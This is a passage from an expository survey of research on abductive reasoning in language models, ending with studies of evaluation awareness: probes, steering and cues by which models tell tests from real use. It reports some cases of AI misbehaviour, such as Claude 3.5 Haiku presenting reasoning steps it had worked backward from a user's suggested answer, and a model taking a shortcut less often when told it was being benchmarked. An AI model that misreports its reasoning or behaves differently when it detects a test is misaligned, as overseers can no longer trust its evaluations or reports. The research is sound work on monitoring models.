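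To separate these possibilities, researchers could give the model all the evidence at once in a fresh session. If it did no better than when it received the evidence bit by bit, the cause would be a lack of knowledge, not anchoring. Researchers could also hide the model's earlier answers. Without such comparisons, the experiment shows that these models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer, but it doesn't show the reason.

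An agent at work also receives its evidence one file at a time. The result suggests that if it opens the configuration file first, sees "Example Corp" and concludes that the folder is a test, it may not revise that conclusion when it reaches the eleven years of edits.

### Asking questions and finding the cause

The payroll agent can also choose what to look at next. Peirce thought that good inquiry depended on asking questions that take little effort to answer and divide the possibilities well. Five tasks in *AbductionBench* test a similar skill. In most of them the model plays a doctor who questions a patient or orders tests, and in another it investigates a fault in a cloud computing system.

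The questions became less useful as the sessions went on. A grader that knew the right answer counted a question as relevant if it moved the investigation toward that answer. The share of relevant questions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers point out that only the longer sessions have late steps, and those tend to be the harder cases, so some of the decline would appear even if no model got worse during a session. The grading may also undervalue questions that rule out other explanations. For example, a question that lets a doctor rule out a heart attack is useful even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia, but a grader looking for steps toward pneumonia might not count it.

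Sessions that began with a relevant question ended in the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that a good first question causes a good diagnosis, because a model that already suspects the right disease will ask about it. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. In an interactive version of the DDXPlus diagnosis task, the small Gemma-4-E2B scored 44%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model overall, scored 22%. Each model had only 50 patients. A simple search program supplied the patients' answers, so the task may have measured how well a model's wording suited the program. On the cloud task, the best model identified both the type of fault and the faulty component in only 10% of cases, and four models never did.

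Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, found that models often recognized that a formal system had changed but struggled to identify the changes. Their framework, Elenchos, gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second version that might have different rules. The models had to say whether any rules had changed and, if so, which ones. When several changes interacted, models frequently found only some of them. Letting models reason for longer helped only modestly, though the researchers regard that finding as preliminary.

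According to *AbductionBench*, a model in Elenchos can run experiments on the altered system and must choose its diagnosis from a fixed set of possible alterations. Models therefore have trouble working back from odd behavior to its cause even when they don't have to invent a new kind of hypothesis. A payroll agent with the same weakness might see that the folder is artificial but be unable to tell whether a teacher, a security team or an AI developer built it. Those three explanations call for different behavior, so an overseer can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it has noticed something odd.

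### How quickly these results go out of date

Scores can change quickly, as they did on True Detective. In the survey, which Salimi and colleagues published in April 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 42.9% of the mysteries, slightly below the human average of 47%. In the later *AbductionBench*, Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 73.3%.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. *AbductionBench* sampled 50 stories, giving a margin of error of about 12 points. The prompts also differed, and at least one in *AbductionBench* included a warning that the obvious reading of these puzzles is usually wrong, which is a substantial hint. The stories have been in a public dataset since 2023, so newer models may have seen the solutions. Even so, a 30-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, and it would be rash to claim that models still do worse than the average person on this test. The best human solvers, who score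 over 80%, may still be ahead.

None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026. The findings about scoring are the most likely to apply to those models too, since a grader who accepts only one explanation will mark down good alternatives whoever writes them. Chen and colleagues found that models from 2025 and earlier failed to generate complicated hypotheses, which is less likely to hold for the newer models.

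The findings about revision and questioning are the most open to doubt. To keep costs down, *AbductionBench* ran each of those sessions only once. It also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can only be set to a minimum. A model that can't reason before each answer is more likely to repeat its last one. Developers often deploy agents with reasoning on, so the 2% correction rate comes from models under a restriction that a working agent may not have.

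## Explanations formed without written reasoning

An overseer could read the payroll agent's whole chain of thought and find no mention of a test, even though the agent had treated the folder as one. Most of the network's computation does not appear in its written reasoning. To find out whether this computation includes hypotheses, researchers compare models' predictions with those of an ideal reasoner, and read and alter the models' activations.

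### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned its highest probability to "Polish", though the prompt did not state that the task was to name nationalities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers the task from the examples.

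To continue a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a *concept*. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The ideal prediction is an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

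The factor p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of the output if a given concept produced the prompt. The factor p(concept | prompt) is the probability of that concept given the prompt, called its posterior. The integral adds up the product of these two factors over every concept. With a short list of concepts, it is an ordinary sum.

In the folder example, the posteriors were 48% for a test, 29% for a careless firm and 24% for a tutorial. Suppose that a script recording the agent's actions appears in half of test folders, 1% of real firms' folders and no tutorial folders. The probability of finding such a script is 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.01 + 0.24 × 0, or about 24%. An agent could arrive at this figure without writing the word "test". It would not have performed inference to the best explanation (IBE), because it would have averaged over all the hypotheses without accepting any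 of them.

As examples accumulate, though, one concept comes to dominate the average. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples and θ a rival. After n examples, Bayes' theorem multiplies the rival's prior odds against θ* by exp(n·rₙ), where

rₙ = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)].

If the examples fit θ* better, rₙ is negative and the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. If each example is half as probable under the rival as under θ*, ten examples cut the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. Averaging over concepts then gives nearly the same prediction as choosing the best one.

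The proof depends on strong assumptions. Documents must come from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states, and the language model must have learned their probabilities exactly. The true concept must be among those the model learned in training, which rules out van Fraassen's bad lot by assumption. The examples must also favor the true concept strongly enough to outweigh the strangeness of the prompt, since biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues trained networks on a small artificial dataset generated this way. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones.

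Even a perfect match with the formula would not distinguish a model that considers concepts from the clerk with the chart.

### How closely models match the ideal

Small networks trained on artificial data predict almost as well as the ideal predictor. In experiments for *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, essentially matched the ideal predictor after three or four examples.

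In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran a more demanding test, calculating in advance how an ideal Bayesian predictor would go wrong. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of symbols, and each half of the pair followed its own random process. Then they scrambled the labels so that the two halves no longer behaved independently. A predictor that still assumes independence can never fit such a sequence, however long it is. From the training setup alone, Feder and Urbanke predicted a lasting loss of 2.237 bits per token compared with a predictor that knows the true source. After 1,024 tokens, the loss was 2.299 bits for the ideal Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. Both gave the next token roughly a fifth of its probability under the true source.

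This is a small example of the bad lot problem. The true process was not among those that training had made available as hypotheses, so more evidence led the transformer to the best of the wrong hypotheses.

General-purpose models have given less tidy results. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a property that a Bayesian learner must have whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. Imagine a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model predicts the next result. It then invents some patients, adds them to its prompt and predicts again. The invented patients contain no new information, so on average the prediction should stay where it was:

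p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ).

Here z₁ to zₙ are the known results, and Zₙ₊ₖ is the result k places later. On three artificial problems, the researchers found settings where this held for short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that their test assumes a learner who knows that order is irrelevant. A model trained on human writing has good reason to expect order to matter, and a Bayesian with that expectation could drift too. Even if this reply is right, the drift would be a problem for an overseer. An agent that imagines what the unopened files in the folder contain could become more confident that it is being tested without opening any of them.

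A modified Bayesian account does predict some behavior of general-purpose models very well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how often it went on to answer in character. They also *steered* the model, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to push it toward a persona. Their account starts from Bayes' theorem in logarithmic form:

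log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)],

where c is the persona, c′ is any other behavior and x is the set of examples. Steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, while examples change the second, the evidence. After the researchers fitted the account to part of the data, its predictions for the rest correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98.

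In the modified account, each new example counts for less than the one before, whereas an ordinary Bayesian gives equal weight to independent examples of equal strength. The account also implies that behavior changes suddenly, because steady increases in the log odds barely change a probability near 0 or 1 but change it quickly near one half. If an agent's view of its situation works the same way, one more odd file could abruptly change how it treats the folder.

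### A belief inside a very small network

Apart from the steering, all of this evidence comes from comparing inputs with outputs. One of the four tests proposed earlier requires researchers to alter a hypothesis inside the model and see whether several expectations change together. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did this in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, using transformers with only 4,051 weights each.

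The training text consisted of groups of three symbols, one for a cause with two possible values and two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability p. The symbols came in random order, so both effects often came first and the network had to predict the cause. If p is 0.8, one effect puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of the matching cause. Two effects that agree raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, while two that disagree cancel out.

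Mohammadpour and Franke taught each network three sets of symbols, but for one set they never trained it to infer the cause from both effects. The networks made that inference anyway, though with less confidence than they should have had under Bayes' theorem. They had apparently carried the method over from the other two sets.

The researchers then found a direction in the activations that tracked which value of the cause the evidence favored. Pushing the activations along this direction shifted the network's prediction of the cause. It also shifted the prediction of an effect the network hadn't yet seen, by close to the amount that Bayes' theorem requires. This would not be expected if the network only stored separate answers, so the result is good evidence that it uses an internal hypothesis. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that the result does not transfer directly to large models. The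 network also had only two hypotheses to choose between, both of which appeared in its training text, so it selected a hypothesis rather than inventing one.

### A diagnosis that appears nowhere in the text

With a large model, the easiest place to look for an unwritten hypothesis is in the probabilities of the words that would state it. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026), tried this with 392 published medical cases. Older models had proposed diagnoses for each case, and physicians had marked which were correct. The researchers gave each case description to a separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured the *perplexity* of each proposed diagnosis:

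perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | case, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)],

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the diagnosis. The more predictable the words are, the lower the perplexity.

Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, compared with 133.3 for incorrect ones, but the overlap was large. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about two times in three. In roughly nine lists out of ten, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average of the incorrect ones, but it did not reliably beat the strongest of them, which is necessary for choosing the best explanation.

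Perplexity is a poor measure of belief partly because it depends on the wording. After "Guillain", the rest of "Guillain-Barré syndrome" is almost certain, which lowers the perplexity whatever is wrong with the patient. A separate model also calculated the perplexity scores, so they don't show which diagnosis the original models favored internally.

Anthropic's researchers found more direct evidence in activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces part of a network with a substitute trained to do the same job in a form people can interpret. The substitute works with *features*, internal signals that each respond to a recognizable topic. Researchers can then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model produces an answer.

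Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the prompt, Anthropic described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" had not appeared in the prompt or in anything Claude had written so far.

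The trace showed features for the patient's condition activating features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two Claude was about to name. Features for a rival diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders, were active at the same time.

To check whether the preeclampsia features affected the answer, the researchers suppressed them. The features for the further symptoms weakened, and Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This is strong evidence that, at least in this case, Claude had formed an unwritten hypothesis that nobody had supplied and used it to choose what to ask next.

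This is only one case, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis, and the researchers describe the trace as partial. A chain of associations could also produce the same pattern: pregnancy and high blood pressure are associated with preeclampsia, which is associated with visual disturbances. A doctor comparing explanations would choose a question because the answer would distinguish between them. In another of Anthropic's cases, a man was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

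### Words that the model is ready to write

Tracing one answer takes a lot of work, so researchers also use quicker tools. A network processes text through a series of layers and makes its prediction from the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, describes the *logit lens*, which applies the prediction step to an earlier layer to see which words the network would predict from there.

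In July 2026 Anthropic published a refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the current token or any later one, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and E for the average. Applying J(ℓ) to a layer's activations and then running the usual prediction step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write at some point, though not necessarily next.

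The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" later on, though neither word appeared in the output. The lens also showed words about a bug when the model read faulty code, and words for a *prompt injection*, which is text planted to hijack a model, when it read suspicious search results. The search example is close to abduction, since an attack would explain why a search result contains instructions. But the model may only have recognized a familiar kind of text, and no one replaced the hypothesis with another to see which of the model's other expectations would change.

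The researchers did make swaps in a simpler task. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the part of the activations for "soccer" with the part for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

A word can be missing from the lens even when the model is using the information. When the model was asked to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens while the model read the story. It did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. So an overseer who looks for "test" in the lens and doesn't find it can't conclude that the agent has missed the signs of a test. The lens also works on single tokens, and many ideas take several. *A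 Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside commentary that Anthropic requested, calls the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. The reviewer expected the lens to be useful but limited, for instance as a source of hypotheses about a model's odd behavior.

Altering activations has difficulties too, because a change can affect more than its target. *Stories in Space* (2026) used probes to track a model's beliefs about concepts as a story unfolded, and found that steering the model toward sadness also changed its belief in anger. Similarly, steering the payroll agent toward "test" might also affect how suspicious or cautious it is. If its behavior then changed, the cause could be either the shift toward "test" or that side effect.

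A model sometimes reaches a conclusion before it writes any reasoning for it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes on the activations of a model making forecasts, and found that the model had largely settled on its forecast before its written reasoning began. The probes also detected the influence of evidence that the chain of thought didn't mention, and gave better confidence estimates than the model's stated ones. Anthropic found a more troubling case through circuit tracing. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation it couldn't do and suggested an answer, Claude worked backward from the suggestion to find an intermediate step that would lead there, then presented the steps as if they had led to the answer.

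### Explaining an observation with facts from training

Claude learned about preeclampsia from its training text, which surely included many worked cases it could imitate. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could explain an observation without such cases, using facts that it had learned only as general descriptions and that were absent from the prompt. The payroll agent would need this ability if it had read that developers plant passwords to test agents but had never seen a transcript of such a test.

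The experiments used three imaginary chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The first experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot. These described how the chatbots behave but contained no samples of their replies.
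2. They gave the trained model a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots. The prompt contained neither the chatbots' names nor their descriptions.
3. They asked the model for its name and how it behaves. Since the earlier replies appeared to be its own, this amounted to asking which chatbot had written them.

GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and seeing one or more German replies raised this to at least 84%. The next most common chatbot, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. Models that had not learned the descriptions never identified the chatbots.

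GPT-4o failed on the other two chatbots. After replies full of vowel-initial words, it named Axolotl less often than before it had seen any. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Imran and colleagues suggest that the names "Axolotl" and "Albatross" may be harder to produce because they take more tokens, but note that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described those chatbots' behavior less accurately. The clues may also be harder to detect. German is easy to recognize, but a few wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, and a model that receives tokens instead of letters may not detect which letters its words begin with.

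### Reasoning or association

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations of the success with Pangolin. The first is that the model uses latent multi-step reasoning. It infers from the replies that the speaker always answers in German, which is an abduction, and then recalls that Pangolin is the chatbot that does so. The second is that the model relies on association. Training on the descriptions places its internal representations of "Pangolin" and "replies in German" close together, so German text activates both the description and the name.

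They also suggest questions that could distinguish reasoning from association. A model that reasons should be able to answer "Which chatbot would *not* have written these replies?" It should also be able to say whether it has the name of an amphibian, which requires a further step from the name to the animal. They argue that association alone would not support either answer. They used neither question in their two experiments, in which they asked only for a name and a description.

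The amphibian question seems better than the negative one, which an associative system might answer by naming any chatbot it didn't associate with the replies. To say whether the chatbot has an amphibian's name, the system would have to use its conclusion for a purpose that the training descriptions never mentioned. A correct answer could still come from a longer chain of associations, so it would be best to combine the question with changes to the model's activations.

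In their second experiment, the researchers removed the sample replies from the prompt as well. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on Axolotl's style, only one of which had already learned the chatbots' descriptions. Over seven rounds of training, they raised the share of words beginning with a vowel in the examples from between 30% and 40% to over 90%. The version that knew the descriptions picked up the style faster. Half of its words began with vowels after four rounds, while the other version took seven to reach that level.

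If the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was being trained to be Axolotl, it should have called itself Axolotl more and more often. The share of answers in which it did so rose only until the second round, then mostly fell, and was below its starting level from the sixth round on. The sharp rise in words beginning with a vowel came in the fourth round, after that share had begun to fall.

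Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether this counts against abduction. The model may have forgotten the name, since training on new material often erases older material. But the faster learning also has simpler explanations. Reading about a chatbot that favors vowels may make that style easier to learn, even if the model never infers which chatbot it is. The comparison model wasn't trained on any descriptions, so the experiment can't rule this out. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same descriptions, but with the behaviors assigned to no one in particular.

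The first experiment is better evidence for out-of-context abduction than the second, and that evidence is one success in six combinations of model and chatbot. Both models are now old, and Imran and colleagues expect larger models to do better, so the two models' failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Patterns spread across training data

In Imran and colleagues' first experiment, the possible explanations came from training and the observation came from the prompt, but in earlier work the observations were scattered through the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far "City 50337" is from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. The city was Paris, but no statement identified it. Asked afterward what City 50337 was, or what people commonly eat there, the model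 often answered correctly, with no written reasoning and none of the distances in its prompt.

In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down the function. Performance was unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for complicated patterns. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt, it essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests the model had worked out the answer during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the problem when asked.

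Treutlein and colleagues call this ability *inductive* out-of-context reasoning. The label fits the coin task, where the model estimates a frequency from many flips. The city task is closer to abduction, because the city being Paris would explain all the distances. But the model need not have considered Paris as a hypothesis. Training adjusts the weights to predict distances better, and a representation of City 50337 that resembles the one for Paris does this well.

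A model can also draw conclusions about itself this way. Imran and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to show a particular behavior and found that the models could describe it, though no training example had described it.

Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a developer might delete every document that states a piece of dangerous knowledge, yet leave enough hints in other documents for a model to work it out. The same could happen with testing methods. A developer could remove every article that explains how planted passwords work as bait, but leave in thousands of project folders, some made for tests and others by real firms. A model could learn to tell the two kinds apart from the folders themselves.

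## How models tell a test from real use

During a retrieval exercise in 2024, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus speculated that somebody had inserted some text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, trace the first reports of evaluation awareness to this remark. The remark has the form of an abduction, because text that doesn't belong is surprising and either a joke or a test would explain it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and had asked safety researchers to be honest about what was happening.

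A model may write "this is a test" because that would explain many features of the prompt, or by reflex, because the prompt is laid out like the exam questions in its training text. Inference can also rely on layout, since a bare multiple-choice question is good evidence of a test. Conflicting evidence helps distinguish inference from reflex. Suppose a teacher pastes in a multiple-choice question and explains that the quiz goes out to a class in an hour. A model that had inferred from the layout that it was being tested should now doubt that conclusion, while a model that only reacts to the layout would still say it was being tested.

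### Three senses of evaluation awareness

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell a test from real use, its tendency to consider the question unprompted, and sometimes what it does with the answer. The payroll agent might correctly say whether the Example Corp folder is a test when asked, yet repair a hundred such folders without considering the question. Or it might conclude that the folder is a test but leave the password alone for some other reason.

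Researchers measure a model's ability to tell a test from real use by asking it or training a probe on its activations, and its tendency to do so by reading what it writes unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measure only the ability, because they regard methods for measuring the tendency as less developed. OpenAI counts awareness of alignment tests as one kind of metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about feedback and oversight.

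The easiest way to study whether a model acts differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the writer peralice added a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one task, but the models' different responses to the same information illustrate why *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognizing a test as distinct from the propensity to act on it.

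### The reasons models give

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify 400 texts, half from tests and half from real use, and to point out their evidence step by step. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then categorized the main reason in each chain of thought.

*Task formatting* covers features like lettered answer options, and *artificial inputs* covers invented names and simplified data. One of the researchers' examples of an artificial input is a request to name the city in a sentence about arriving in "Exampleville". *Known benchmark* means the model recalled a particular test, and *purpose* means it reasoned about why someone would send such a prompt.

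| Model | Artificial inputs | Task formatting | Known benchmark | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

In the three models with fewer than 5 billion weights, formatting and artificial inputs made up at least 90% of the stated reasons. In the two largest models they made up 60% to 66%, while purpose and known benchmarks together rose to about 35%.

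The four categories don't quite fit Singh and Chaudhary's conclusion that small models match patterns and larger ones begin to grasp the context. Noticing "Exampleville" can start an abduction, because a made-up city is surprising and a test would explain it, whereas recalling a benchmark takes only memory. Only reasoning about purpose clearly involves an inference, and its share never reached 20%. Within the Gemma family, the share for formatting fell by only two points between the 4B and 12B models, and nearly all the change came from artificial inputs.

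Singh and Chaudhary also looked for the words that drove the answers, using a method called *integrated gradients*. They had the two Phi-3 models answer with a single word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and fed in the prompt at gradually increasing strength, from blank to full, in 50 steps. At each step they measured how much a small change in each token would shift the answer. The score for token i is roughly

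xᵢ · (1/50) Σₖ ∂F(kx/50)/∂xᵢ, for k from 1 to 50,

where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token, x is the whole prompt, and F is the network's score for "Evaluation" minus its score for "Deployment". In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the total signal. In Phi-3 Medium they carried about 45%.

The smaller model relied on fewer words, which is consistent with it reacting to a few familiar markers. But a good reasoner may also base a conclusion on one decisive clue, and a model reacting to the general style of a text would rely on many words. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

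A further experiment suggests that surface cues don't fully explain the verdicts of even the smallest models. The researchers had a language model rewrite 200 test-like prompts to sound like real requests while keeping the technical content. If the small models had relied only on wording and layout, nearly all of their verdicts should have changed. On average, 54% changed in the three smallest models and 43% in the other three. The rewriting may have missed some cues, or the content itself may still have looked like a test.

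The stated reasons have weaknesses as evidence, some of which Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. A model told to point out evidence may cite some that didn't produce its verdict. The judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, but it had to pick one main reason even when a model gave several. Larger models also write better explanations in general, so some of the shift may be in how well they describe a verdict rather than how they reach it. The table doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that the larger models' reasons led to more accurate verdicts.

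### A signal that models seldom put into words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models (7 to 49 billion weights) represent internally with what they write. To build a probe, they reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one was framed as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two framings to get a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

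They tried the probe on prompts that weren't used to build it: 100 real conversations and 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Every model scored an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. That is well above guessing and better than probes that used random directions, but an AUROC of 0.7 still means ranking three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Other layers did worse, and some fell below 0.5. In Nemotron3-49B, the largest model, the signal was clear only in the earliest layers unless the researchers averaged over all the tokens of a prompt.

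The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model to MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated each response for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). The share of responses scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt and capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which would cut off any later remark.

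One would expect a gap like this if a model's ability to recognize a test is separate from its tendency to mention it. People taking an exam know that it is an exam, but few of them write that on their paper.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were the ones that led models to mention testing. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Its absolute value stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

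The low correlation is only weak evidence that internal and stated awareness are unrelated, because remarks about testing were too rare for the experiment to find a strong relation. Counting each response separately, even a probe that ranked every response flagged for such a remark above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B. All the prompts were also tests, and a probe that can tell tests from conversations may not be able to rank one test against another. The low correlation does show that an overseer couldn't use this probe to predict which test prompts would draw a remark.

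Steering gave a clearer connection. When the researchers pushed activations toward the test end of the direction, the average rating rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and some settings made it return nothing. Steering along the direction can therefore make a model write about being tested. The researchers didn't measure whether the model's other expectations changed too, as they should if it is using the hypothesis as an explanation.

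Copies of the Olmo models saved at several stages of training show when the signal appears. It was already there in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. It became clearer after the next stage, in which the models learned to imitate sample responses, and then stayed much the same. Stated awareness also rose at that stage, from 0.5% to 3.7% of responses in the 7B model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32B model. A model can therefore learn to represent the difference between a benchmark question and a conversation just by reading examples of both, without practice at being tested.

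### A belief or a style of text

A probe that separates benchmark questions from conversations may be detecting whether the model represents the prompt as a test, or only whether the prompt is multiple choice. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Llama 3.1 8B. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in both format and purpose. To separate the two, Devbunova added real requests rewritten in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which stand in for tests that look like conversation. A second, "paired" probe was trained on all four groups.

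| Share labeled "test" | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Real requests | Real requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format of the prompts. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone made almost no difference, so the rigid template mattered rather than the prose style. This is a serious problem for earlier claims based on such probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats it as a central concern and uses rewritten prompts as a control.

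The paired probe could have learned to recognize each prompt's source rather than its purpose, because it saw examples from all four groups in training. Devbunova takes the probe's success as a sign that the model does represent a prompt's purpose, once training separates purpose from format, but this seems too generous. When Devbunova tried the probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it labeled every one of them real use, though a probe that had learned to recognize tests should have caught at least some.

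It's also unclear whether calling a rewritten request a test is an error. Once a user's question has been turned into a bare multiple-choice item with no signs of its origin, "test" is the best explanation of what remains. A fairer experiment would include both the test format and the signs of real use in the same prompt. One of Singh and Chaudhary's examples of real use comes close. The developer of a statistics tutoring app wants to check an exercise about drawing a heart from a deck of cards before releasing an update. If the developer also pasted in the four answer options, a probe for format should classify the prompt as a test, while the result of a probe for the model's view of the situation should depend on whether the model had taken the story about the app into account.

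Heidari and colleagues' probe is less exposed to this criticism. The prompts in each training pair shared their content and style, so the probe cannot have learned to detect multiple choice from them. But a multiple-choice layout might still activate the direction the probe uses, because exams and evaluators appear together in the model's training text. That would be an association of the kind Gottlieb and colleagues describe, and the AUROC would look the same whether the model had only made this association or believed it was being tested. At most, these results show that the models represent some prompts as resembling an evaluation. Whether that representation amounts to a belief depends on what else the model does with it.

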